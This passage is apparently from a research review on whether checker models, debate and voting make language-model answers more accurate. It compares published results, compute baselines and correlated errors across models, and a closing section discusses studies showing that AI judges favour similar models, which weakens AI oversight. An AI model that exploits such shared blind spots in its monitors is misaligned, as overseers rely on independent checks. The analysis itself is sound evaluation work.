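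Li and colleagues trained one version on 4,721 biomedical questions and another on 9,000 general questions that require information from several documents. They tested both on the three parts of RAGTruth, which cover summarizing, answering questions and describing data, and on FaithBench, another test of faithfulness. The average share of answers consistent with the documents rose from 55.2% to 74.9% after biomedical training and to 75.2% after general training. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a source document fully supports an answer, the score rose from 57.1% to 85.2% after biomedical training and to 80.1% after general training.

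### How much of the gain comes from the checker

These gains are large for a small model, and they show that a blind checker can provide a useful training signal. Because they reflect the effect of training, they do not measure how many errors the same checker would catch in the answers of a solver whose weights stayed fixed.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of training, both of which use the checker's answers to determine the reward. In one, the algorithm learns only from the solver's texts, and in the other it also learns from the checker's. The table shows average results for the three parts of RAGTruth and for three sets of questions that require several facts.

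| Training questions | Test | Learning from the solver's texts | Learning from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | RAGTruth | 70.8% | 74.9% |
| Biomedical | FACTS Grounding | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| Biomedical | Questions needing several facts | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| General | RAGTruth | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| General | FACTS Grounding | 80.1% | 76.6% |
| General | Questions needing several facts | 31.6% | 37.8% |

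Practice in checking helped the model combine facts, whether it trained on biomedical or general questions. Its effect on faithfulness was less consistent. With biomedical questions, it raised scores on RAGTruth and FACTS Grounding by about four points each. With general questions, it made almost no difference on RAGTruth and lowered the FACTS Grounding score by 3.5 points. Li and colleagues report 80.1% as the main FACTS Grounding result for general training, the same figure as in the run that learned only from the solver's texts.

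None of these comparisons isolates the effect of hiding the solver's draft from the checker. That would require training the same model with a checker that could read the draft, and comparing the results. Li and colleagues argue that hiding the draft keeps the checker from repeating the solver's errors. The 2023 biography experiment makes this plausible, but the MARCH results would look the same if most of the benefit came from rewarding agreement with the documents.

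Some of the improvement might come from almost any further training. On the questions that require several facts, the original model was right 19.3% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained it with an ordinary reward model, which scores the general quality of answers, not specifically their faithfulness to documents. This raised accuracy to 44.7% in one set of runs and 48.7% in the other, compared with 35.7% and 37.8% for MARCH alone. Adding MARCH to the ordinary training raised accuracy by about five more points. This further gain is probably a better estimate of the checker's contribution on these questions than the rise from 19.3%. Li and colleagues report no such comparison for the faithfulness tests.

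The way the researchers chose the final model also favors high scores. They saved a version every 20 training steps and reported the one with the best average on the evaluation benchmarks. At the published settings, they would have had about 7 versions to choose from for biomedical training and about 14 for general training. Picking the best of 14 could add a few points by luck, but is very unlikely to add 20. Choosing the version on a separate set of questions would have avoided this problem.

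The results also depend on details of the training. When Li and colleagues changed the rewards from −1 and 0 to 0 and 1, average performance after biomedical training fell from 59.1% to 50.4%. Adding 1 to every reward does not change which answers are better, so a drop this large suggests that another run could give noticeably different scores. One starting score is also uncertain, because the original model's result for describing data is 48.7% in the main comparison but 28.7% in the comparison of training methods.

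The grader was another language model, Qwen3-235B. The trained model wrote eight answers to each question, the grader judged each one, and the majority verdict counted. People had labeled errors in the RAGTruth and FaithBench data, but not in these new answers. In the version published in July 2026, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model used as a grader may favor certain styles or text like its own. Bias toward its own model family is less of a concern for the main results, since the trained model was a Llama. It could matter more for their test with Qwen3-8B, whose FACTS Grounding score rose from 52.4% to about 64%.

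### Accepting only claims with stored evidence

A checker that sees the solver's answer can still do more than repeat it if it has to compare every claim with a source. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) describes such a system, EvidenceLoop, for questions that require several searches. One question asks who Kane Cornes's father is. The researchers used a copy of Wikipedia with the direct answer hidden, so an agent had to find Kane's brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then her husband, Graham Cornes.

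EvidenceLoop stores and numbers every page its solvers find. A solver that proposes an answer must break its reasoning into atomic claims and cite a stored page by number for each one. The checker opens the pages and tests whether each one supports its claim, whether the claims together lead to the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. If something is missing, the checker explains what, and the solver can search again. In the main test, up to three solvers worked in parallel for up to three rounds.

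With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, the share of correct answers rose from 20.0% to 25.0%. It rose from 20.5% to 28.5% with a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 19.0% to 23.5% with GLM-4.5-Air. The test had only 200 questions, so these gains amount to 10, 16 and 9 more correct answers. A single score of about 25% has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, which is larger than two of the three gains. But accuracy rose with all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

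The checker may be responsible for only part of the improvement, because the full system also has parallel searches and the store of evidence, which a lone solver lacks. Removing the checker from the version with the newer DeepSeek-R1 lowered a score for finding the necessary information from 71.5% to 68.6%, and a score for using that information from 25.0 to 23.5. Removing the evidence store instead lowered the first score much further, to 63.0%, but the second only to 24.4. The researchers did not report the share of correct answers without the checker, so its contribution to the 8-point gain is unknown.

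### Checking the steps toward a true-or-false verdict

Fact-checking datasets make it easier to measure the effect of a check, because people have already labeled the claims. Zhao and colleagues used about 8,000 claims that require evidence from several Wikipedia articles. They gave GPT-4o-mini the right evidence for each claim and asked whether the claim was true. Their results therefore show how accurately the model judges other people's claims, not how accurately it writes its own text.

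In the system, GPT-4o-mini replaces descriptions with names, splits the claim into questions, answers them from the evidence and combines the answers. The same model also checks these steps in two ways. For a reasoning step, such as replacing a description with a name, it checks whether the result follows from the input and, if not, redoes the step. This is meant to catch errors like the lost release year in the *War Dogs* example.

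The other check deals with answers that may come from memory instead of the evidence. The model answers the same question again without the documents. If the two answers match, the system treats this as a sign that the model may have ignored the documents and makes it answer again with a supporting quotation. In MARCH, a match counts as confirmation because the checker has the documents. Here the second answer comes from memory, so it shows only what the model would say without them.

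The full system scored 78.5 on the HOVER dataset, compared with 74.1 for GPT-4o-mini alone. On EX-FEVER, the scores were 83.8 and 74.5. These are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to performance on true and false claims. Much of the gain came from splitting the claims, but the check on reasoning mattered more when a claim required more evidence. On HOVER claims that depend on two articles, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 76.7, the system without the reasoning check scored 80.7, and the full system scored 83.3. On claims that depend on four articles, the scores were 68.9, 70.0 and 73.7, so most of the gain disappeared without the check.

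Checking the answers that the model gave from memory added about one point on HOVER and two and a half on EX-FEVER. The check evidently left many made-up facts in place. In a sample of 40 errors, Zhao and colleagues traced 33 to the stage that splits a claim and answers the questions, and they attributed about 24 of those to facts the model had made up.

In *Reasoning Court*, Wu and Cardie (2025) tested a judge that reads the work of two solvers. Each solver searches Wikipedia and writes an answer, and the judge picks one of the answers or writes its own. With GPT-4o-mini in all three roles, the share of correct verdicts on FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, rose from 64.8% for a single searching solver to 74.0%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gain was larger, from 47% to 73%, mostly because the single searching solver did poorly. The same model reached about 70% by reasoning without search.

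In their breakdown, the judge helped when one solver was right and the other wrong, choosing correctly in 80 of 95 FEVER cases and 48 of 53 cases from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. When both solvers gave the same wrong answer, the judge corrected only 1 of 88 cases on FEVER and none of 115 on HotpotQA, even though it could see the solvers' evidence and was allowed to write a different answer.

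### The gains side by side

The table gives the main result of each trial that measured accuracy before and after checking. In every trial, the solver and the checker were copies of the same model.

| Trial | Solver | Checker | Evidence available | Measure | Before | After | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | Llama 65B | Blind | Memory | True claims in biographies | 55.9% | 71.4% | Automatic, using Wikipedia |
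| Du and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Other copies, which see the drafts | Memory | Accuracy of biographies | 66.0% | 73.8% | Language model, using reference biographies |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Blind, in training | Supplied documents | Answers consistent with documents | 55.2% | 74.9–75.2% | Qwen3-235B |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Blind, in training | Supplied documents | FACTS Grounding | 57.1% | 80.1–85.2% | Qwen3-235B |
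| *Demystifying Deep Search* | DeepSeek-R1 | Sees the answer and its sources | Wikipedia search | Correct answers | 20.0% | 25.0% | Known answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Sees each step | Supplied evidence | Verdicts on HOVER (macro-F1) | 74.1 | 78.5 | Human labels |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Sees each step | Supplied evidence | Verdicts on EX-FEVER (macro-F1) | 74.5 | 83.8 | Human labels |
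| Wu and Cardie | GPT-4o-mini | Judge, which sees two answers | Wikipedia search | Correct verdicts on FEVER | 64.8% | 74.0% | Human labels |

A gain can look larger or smaller depending on how it is expressed. EvidenceLoop's rise from 20% to 25% is a gain of five percentage points but a relative gain of 25%. *Demystifying Deep Search* reports a relative gain of 53% in the use of evidence, which is a rise from 15.6 to 23.8 on a scale of 100. Gains can also be expressed as a reduction in errors. In MARCH, training cut the share of inconsistent answers from 44.8% to about 25%, a reduction of a little under half.

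The trials also use different standards of accuracy. The biography trials compare claims with Wikipedia or a reference biography, which comes fairly close to measuring truth. MARCH measures faithfulness to the source document, so an answer that corrects a misprinted dose from memory counts as an error. Faithfulness is the right test for an assistant that summarizes contracts, but it shows little about how often the model is right without a document.

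None of the trials in the table had people grade newly written texts, and none used a checker from another model family, so they do not show whether a second developer's model would make a given solver's writing more accurate. The most direct test would compare the same solver's writing with and without a cross-family checker. People would check the facts in both versions against reliable sources, without knowing which version they were reading.

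### Correcting errors or leaving claims out

A system can make a text more accurate by correcting false claims or by deleting them. Suppose six of a text's ten claims are true, and the checker finds three of the four false ones. If the solver corrects all three, nine of the ten claims (90%) are true. If it deletes them, six of the remaining seven (86%) are true. The scores are close, but the corrected text contains three more true claims.

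In Chain-of-Verification, accuracy rose mostly because the system deleted claims. The average biography went from 16.6 claims to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the shares of true claims gives a rough estimate of 9.3 true and 7.3 false claims before the check, and 8.8 true and 3.5 false ones after it. The system removed about half of the false claims and few of the true ones, which helps readers, but it did not make the biographies more informative.

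The loss of right answers was greater for questions that call for a list, such as politicians born in a particular city. The average number of wrong names per question fell from 2.95 to 0.68, while the number of right names fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The share of names that were right therefore rose from 17% to 36%. Du and colleagues similarly attribute part of their own gain to omission, observing that the copies tended to disagree about uncertain facts and leave them out.

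Measures that score an answer as a whole reward omissions even more. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of being error-free, and one with five claims has a 77% chance. A model could therefore gain 17 points by making half as many claims, even if each claim were no more likely to be right. MARCH's reward has the same effect, because it penalizes one wrong number as much as ten, and an answer with fewer numbers is less likely to contain a wrong one.

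Li and colleagues looked for this effect and found signs of it. The proposer asked fewer questions as training went on, and the decline was steeper when the model also learned from the checker's texts. Instructing the proposer to ask at least three questions largely stopped the decline. But the number of questions does not measure how much information the answers contain. It may have fallen because the solver wrote fewer numbers or because the proposer skipped some, as it did in the Guadeloupe example when it ignored a figure for tremor. Counting the correct facts in each answer before and after training would show how much of the gain came from saying less.

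With MARCH, the model also did better on questions where only a right answer earns credit, so saying less cannot explain all of its improvement. Saying less also cannot explain all of the improvement in the other systems that give a single answer or verdict. EvidenceLoop could not raise its share of correct answers by declining to answer, and its extra correct answers came from making better use of what it had found. It remained about as likely as before to answer without enough evidence, and its score for declining when it lacked the necessary information fell slightly, from 18.8 to 18.0.

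## Comparisons with a single model that checks itself or tries again

Most of these trials compared checked answers with one attempt by the solver alone. A gain over one attempt does not show that a second agent helped, because the pair also used more computation. Suppose a solver answers a question, a checker criticizes the answer and the solver revises it, using three model runs in total, and accuracy on two-option questions rises from 70% to 78%. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote over three independent attempts by the solver would reach 78.4% without a checker. A real vote would gain less, because one model's attempts share errors, but a fair test has to compare the pair with such a vote.

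### Four possible sources of a gain

Besides extra computation, a checker can add a fresh context, a different model, or new evidence such as a search result or a program's output. A fresh context is a new conversation where the solver's answer is presented as someone else's text. Each of these additions, like the extra computation, could improve accuracy, so each needs its own comparison.

| Possible source | Comparison that isolates it |
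|---|---|
| More computation | The pair against the solver alone, with the same budget |
| A fresh context | The same model checking in the same conversation and in a new one |
| A different model | Another model of similar ability against the same model in a new conversation |
| New evidence | The same checker with and without the search engine, documents or program |

A single model can use the same computing budget as a solver-checker pair to answer a question several times and take a majority vote, a method researchers call self-consistency. This works for numbers and multiple-choice answers, but not for proofs or essays, because no two attempts are the same.

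The solver can also make one longer attempt. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single models with groups that produce the same amount of reasoning text. It covers three model families, two sets of questions that each take several facts to answer, and five group designs, including debate and splitting the question into subtasks. The single model matched or beat the groups, except when it used the text it was given too poorly.

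### Early failures of self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and others (2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could lower their accuracy. In *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a similar procedure by having GPT-3.5 review its answer, look for problems and revise. Accuracy fell on all ten sets of questions. It fell slightly on GSM8K's school mathematics, from 75.3% to 74.1%, but much more on a set of science questions, from 86.1% to 57.7%, and on questions about the colors of objects, from 66.1% to 28.3%.

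On another set of questions, about a table of penguins, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one 37% of the time. Telling a model to look for problems probably encourages it to find some even when there are none.

These results are for models from 2023. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, often by rewarding them for correct final answers. These models now do much of their self-correction during the first attempt, as Lu and colleagues suggested for Qwen3.

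### Errors in a model's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models miss their errors because they lack the knowledge to correct them. Each error appeared once in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued, and once, in the same words, in the user's message. With the train problem, the line "2 hours 30 minutes is 2.3 hours" would be either the last thing the model had written or part of a message from the user.

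The measure, called the blind spot, compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model that recovered from 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The models often had the knowledge to correct an error but did not use it when the error was in their own text.

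The blind spot seems to come from training. In five common instruction datasets, at least three quarters of the examples contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two large datasets for reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models trained to reason had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected slightly more errors in their own text than in the user's.

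Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of its own errors. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. A designer can therefore get much of this benefit without a second agent.

A checker in a fresh context also receives the solver's error as someone else's text, so the experiment suggests that a new conversation could help. But most of these errors were planted. When Tsui presented models with errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. Tsui treats this as the minimum share of these errors that the models knew enough to correct. The test contained no correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often a fresh check would change a correct answer to a wrong one.

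### Solving or checking with a fixed budget

Even a useful check may be a poor use of computation. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had the same model write solutions and check them, then compared this with a majority vote that used all the computation for solving. They calculated the cost as

cost = S(1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. In their main experiment λ was 2, because the checks went through the solutions step by step. One solution with one check therefore cost as much as three solutions, and one solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65.

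The solver was Llama-3.1-8B, and the checker was a copy trained on checks written by GPT-4o. The system returned the solution with the highest average score from its checks. On 128 competition problems, it needed eight times as much computation as the vote to match its accuracy when the checks were included, although it needed only a quarter as many solutions. Beating the vote's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much computation, for a gain of at most about five problems.

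Checking helped more on hard problems. The right answer to a hard problem may appear in only a few attempts, so it loses the vote, but a good checker can still pick it out. On very hard competition problems, checking improved on the vote by up to 30% in relative terms. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it almost doubled the vote's success rate but used 256 times the computation.

Voting stopped improving after about 128 attempts, so any remaining budget is better used on checks. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew roughly with the 0.57 power of the budget, and the best number of checks per solution with the 0.39 power. With ten times the budget, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

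Models trained to reason followed the same pattern. With QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, checking needed four times the computation to match a vote and 16 times to beat it by 2.5%. The calculation assumes that the solver and the checker are the same size and that checks are at least about as long as solutions. A smaller checker or shorter checks would need less computation, so checking could compare better with voting if the checks were accurate enough.

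### Groups that review each other

The peer-review method of Xu and colleagues has three copies of GPT-3.5 check one another:

1. Each agent solves the problem separately.
2. Each agent reviews the other two solutions step by step and rates its confidence in each review from 1 to 10.
3. Each agent revises its solution after reading the reviews of it, and the most common final answer wins.

This takes 12 model runs per question: three solutions, six reviews and three revisions. On GSM8K, peer review raised accuracy from 75.3% for a single attempt to 83.2%. A simple vote reached 81.8%, so most of the gain was possible without reviews. Across the ten sets of questions, peer review improved on a single attempt by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and the vote by 2.8.

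None of the methods that the study compared with peer review clearly used as many model runs. Xu and colleagues describe the vote as a choice among "several" attempts. If that means three, the vote used a quarter of peer review's 12 runs. Their debate baseline, with three agents and two rounds, used half. The remaining gain of about two points could come from the reviews or from the extra computation, and a vote among 12 attempts would have helped separate the two effects.

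Xu and colleagues also paired different models on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.4% to 83.0% when it exchanged reviews with Claude Instant, but Claude Instant scored 85.4% alone and gained only 0.6 points from the exchange. A weaker model can gain a lot from a stronger one's reviews, but an operator with access to both might do better to ask the stronger model alone.

*Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) describes a blind check in which two models solve each problem separately, and a third accepts their answer if they agree and it judges the answer correct. A single model was right on 48.7% of the problems, and the pair's answers passed the check on 47.4%. The paper takes the closeness of these figures as a sign that agreement identifies reliable answers.

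The figures do not support that, because one is the share of answers that were right and the other is the share that were accepted. If 49 of 100 answers are right and a check accepts 47, it may have accepted 47 right answers, or 30 right and 17 wrong. The study does not report what share of the accepted answers were right, which would settle the matter. It also does not compare the pair with a method that uses the same amount of computation. In a separate test, a vote among six attempts was right 64.9% of the time, compared with 56.2% when the model always chose the most likely next word. In another, having a model criticize and revise its own answer raised accuracy from 47.2% to 50.6%. The three tests started from different accuracies, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods.

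The largest reported gain is in *Critic-Guided Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reasoning for Reliable Mathematical Problem Solving* (Sharif and Rehman, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B solved GSM8K problems, and one of four checkers judged the solutions. In half of the experiments, the checker also explained what was wrong, and the solver could make up to three attempts in total. Reported accuracy was 72.6–80.1% without this feedback and 85.4–93.6% with it. The gain of up to 13 points is the difference between the two highest figures, which come from different checkers.

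The scores are a poor measure of accuracy, because the checker's verdict decided whether a solution counted as correct. The runs without feedback used the same solver and settings in all four experiments, yet their scores differed by 7.6 points. That difference must come mostly from how strict the checkers were. More attempts also give a lenient checker more chances to accept a wrong answer, which raises the score without improving the solutions.

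Sharif and Rehman did not include a baseline that used as much compute as their system. They compared up to three attempts with one, but did not test the solver with three attempts and no criticism. In their best experiment, 78.0% of solutions passed on the first attempt, and the system averaged about 2.6 model runs per problem. Taking a vote among three attempts and scoring it against the answer key would have required little compute, although some of the checkers were much larger than the solver and used more compute per run.

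### Debate measured against a vote

In most of what researchers call multi-agent debate, models check each other's answers, as in the biography test by Du and colleagues. Two evaluations from 2025 questioned whether the discussion helps.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. Each method used about six model runs per question, but significantly beat a single run prompted to think step by step in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. A majority vote usually did even better than the single run.

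The choice of baseline helps explain why earlier papers reported gains. With GPT-4o-mini, the debates did better in 34 of 45 comparisons with a model that was simply told to answer. Most of that advantage disappeared when the single model had to reason step by step.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of debate from that of the vote that usually follows it. They tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven sets of questions. One copy alone averaged 72.1% accuracy, a vote among the five first answers averaged 76.9%, and the best of nine debate setups averaged 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Voting used less computation than debate because it stopped after the first round.

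Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, which models an agent's belief as an urn in which each ball stands for an answer. Suppose six of ten balls stand for the right answer, so the agent gives it 60% of the time. The agent then hears five answers from agents with the same belief and adds a ball for each. On average, three of the five are right, which makes nine right balls out of 15, or 60% again. A single discussion can raise or lower the share of right balls, but the average share stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

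The result depends on agents giving right and wrong answers equal weight. If a sound argument is more persuasive than a faulty one, discussion can improve accuracy. Choi and colleagues tested a simple way to favor right answers, in which an agent keeps its answer whenever it matches the majority. This raised the accuracy of one form of debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts their theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and others that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions.

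Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to create such conditions with agents that all use the same model. They generated extra first answers and started the debate from a varied selection, which was more likely to include the right answer. They also trained the agents to state their confidence accurately and to take other agents' confidence into account. They report that these methods beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six benchmarks. But the extra answers took more computation, and the training used known right answers. Isolating the value of discussion would require a comparison with a vote that had the same training and the same number of attempts.

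*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) provides the closest comparison at equal compute. It tested 23 open models, most of them small, and compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine separate attempts. The table shows average accuracy.

| Questions | One attempt | Debate | Vote among nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
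| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The only statistically significant difference was between debate and voting on CommonsenseQA. Debate and voting generated nearly the same amount of text, but the debaters also had to read one another's answers. With that reading included, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting and took 1.6 times as long.

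During discussion, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, mostly after the first exchange. But voting over the same number of attempts improved accuracy at least as much.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. With five models that reason at length, the debate transcript filled the space available for text, and agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate first trailed voting by 1.84 points. After the researchers enlarged the space and repeated the affected runs, the gap was 0.06 points.

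In a test of factual writing, a single model's biographies of computer scientists scored 54.6% for accuracy, and debate raised this only to 55.6%. A pool of nine separate biographies scored 64.6%, but that larger margin is hard to interpret because a pool of nine texts is a different product from one revised biography.

### Groups of different models

Critics of debate have often suggested mixing models as the remedy. Zhang and colleagues drew each agent's response at random from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. With Du and colleagues' method, the mixed group averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini agents and 69.9% for Llama agents. With AgentVerse, a more elaborate method, the mixed group scored 74.0%, below the 75.7% of GPT-4o-mini agents.

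The study reports larger gains because it compares the mixed groups with the average of the two single-model groups, whereas an operator would compare them with the better one. It also did not test a vote across both models. On the seven benchmarks where voting was possible, voting among GPT-4o-mini's own answers averaged 80.4%, and the best mixed debate averaged 80.0%. This comparison somewhat favors voting, because the debaters were not told to reason step by step.

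Later evidence gives less support to debate between different models. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), groups of three different small models mostly did no better than the best group built from one model. Ferreira and colleagues compared debates by 80 teams of three different models with votes among nine attempts by the same models. The votes averaged 89.4% accuracy and the debates 88.4%, and the difference was nearly the same when they repeated the test with other questions. Debates by teams of four different models were about as accurate as votes among the same models' attempts.

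A different model can still help. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak and middling models beat their own best member by at least ten points. In those cases, debate gained 13.5 points over the best member and voting gained 16.4, so counting answers was enough to benefit from the models' different errors. These tests do not cover tasks where answers are hard to count, which is where a reviewing checker has the clearest role. On one such task, Song's test with planted errors, a different model had no significant advantage.

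### New evidence from tools

AgentVerse was also the clearest exception among the debate methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. With GPT-4o-mini on the programming problems of HumanEval, it solved 85.6%, compared with 78.1% for a single step-by-step attempt and at most 73.8% for the other debate methods. Unlike the other debate methods, AgentVerse runs the program and gives the agents the result, which is evidence they could not get from further discussion. But on a second set of programming problems, it solved 58.9%, less than the single attempt's 62.3%.

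Such a group should be compared with a single agent that can also run and revise its programs. The same applies to factual questions. If a checker with a search engine corrects a date that the solver recalled wrongly, the solver might have corrected it with the same search. Researchers can credit the second agent with an improvement only if both arrangements had the same tools.

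## Measurements of errors that models share

Without new evidence, a checker can catch an error only if it does not make the same one. Software engineers studied this problem decades before language models existed and found that people who work separately still make many of the same mistakes.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and compares their results. With three versions, the computer can take a majority vote, but with two it can only detect whether they agree, as with a solver and a checker in a blind check. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps (movable parts of the wing), and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing critical software by running two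 versions and treating a result as correct whenever the two agreed.

These uses assume that two versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities, working separately, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have screened out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

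Twenty-three of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Programs from both universities had the shared faults, so local teaching does not explain them.

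One of these faults was in a test of whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification, which engineers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They also suggested that individual slips are easier to catch in testing, so common faults would make up a larger share of those left in the finished programs. The same could happen when a language model corrects its own slips before a checker sees the answer.

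Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the researchers' response, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. The original paper concluded that calculations that assume failures are independent overestimate the method's reliability, not that the method is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They had 23 models from several developers each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed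 at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Geometry was again the main cause of the failures. The specification calls for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far too large. An ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles caused some of the other failures.

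A majority vote among three programs still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of that gain came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which any two better programs could outvote. Voting did little to prevent failures caused by shared faults. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times.

### How often two wrong answers match

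If two language models both answer a question wrongly but choose different answers, a blind check would reveal the disagreement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models that were both wrong chose the same answer. They used multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and from 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

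When both models in a pair were wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

Matches this frequent remove much of the advantage of having several options. The earlier example of a blind check had error rates of 30% and 20% and an error correlation of 0.4. If the two models gave the same answer in a third of the cases where both were wrong, 93.4% of accepted answers would be correct. If they did so in 60% of those cases, the figure would be 88.8%.

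Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs matched most often. Pairs from the same developer matched 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face, after adjustment for other characteristics. Pairs with the same basic architecture matched 7.6 points more often on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also matched more often than two models of average accuracy, by about 13.5 points on Helm and about five points on Hugging Face.

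One possible reason is that strong models get the easy questions right, and the remaining questions often have one especially tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the same right answer.

Models from different developers can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related.

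They also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it counted shared wrong answers as right. It underrated more accurate models because it gave them no credit for correct answers to questions it had answered wrongly.

### Similar models and favorable verdicts

Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA:

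similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would, if they were independent, both be right on 81% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity score is about 0.46, where 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it distinguishes a near tie between two options from a firm choice.

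The researchers had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 exam questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B got 51% correct on a multiple-choice version of the exam and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

Across all the models, judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84). This was partly because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This is evidence that judges favor similar models even outside their own family. But the score counts every accepted answer, so it does not show how many of the additional accepted answers were wrong.

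Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main explanation. The researchers did not establish the cause.

### Nine judges worth about two

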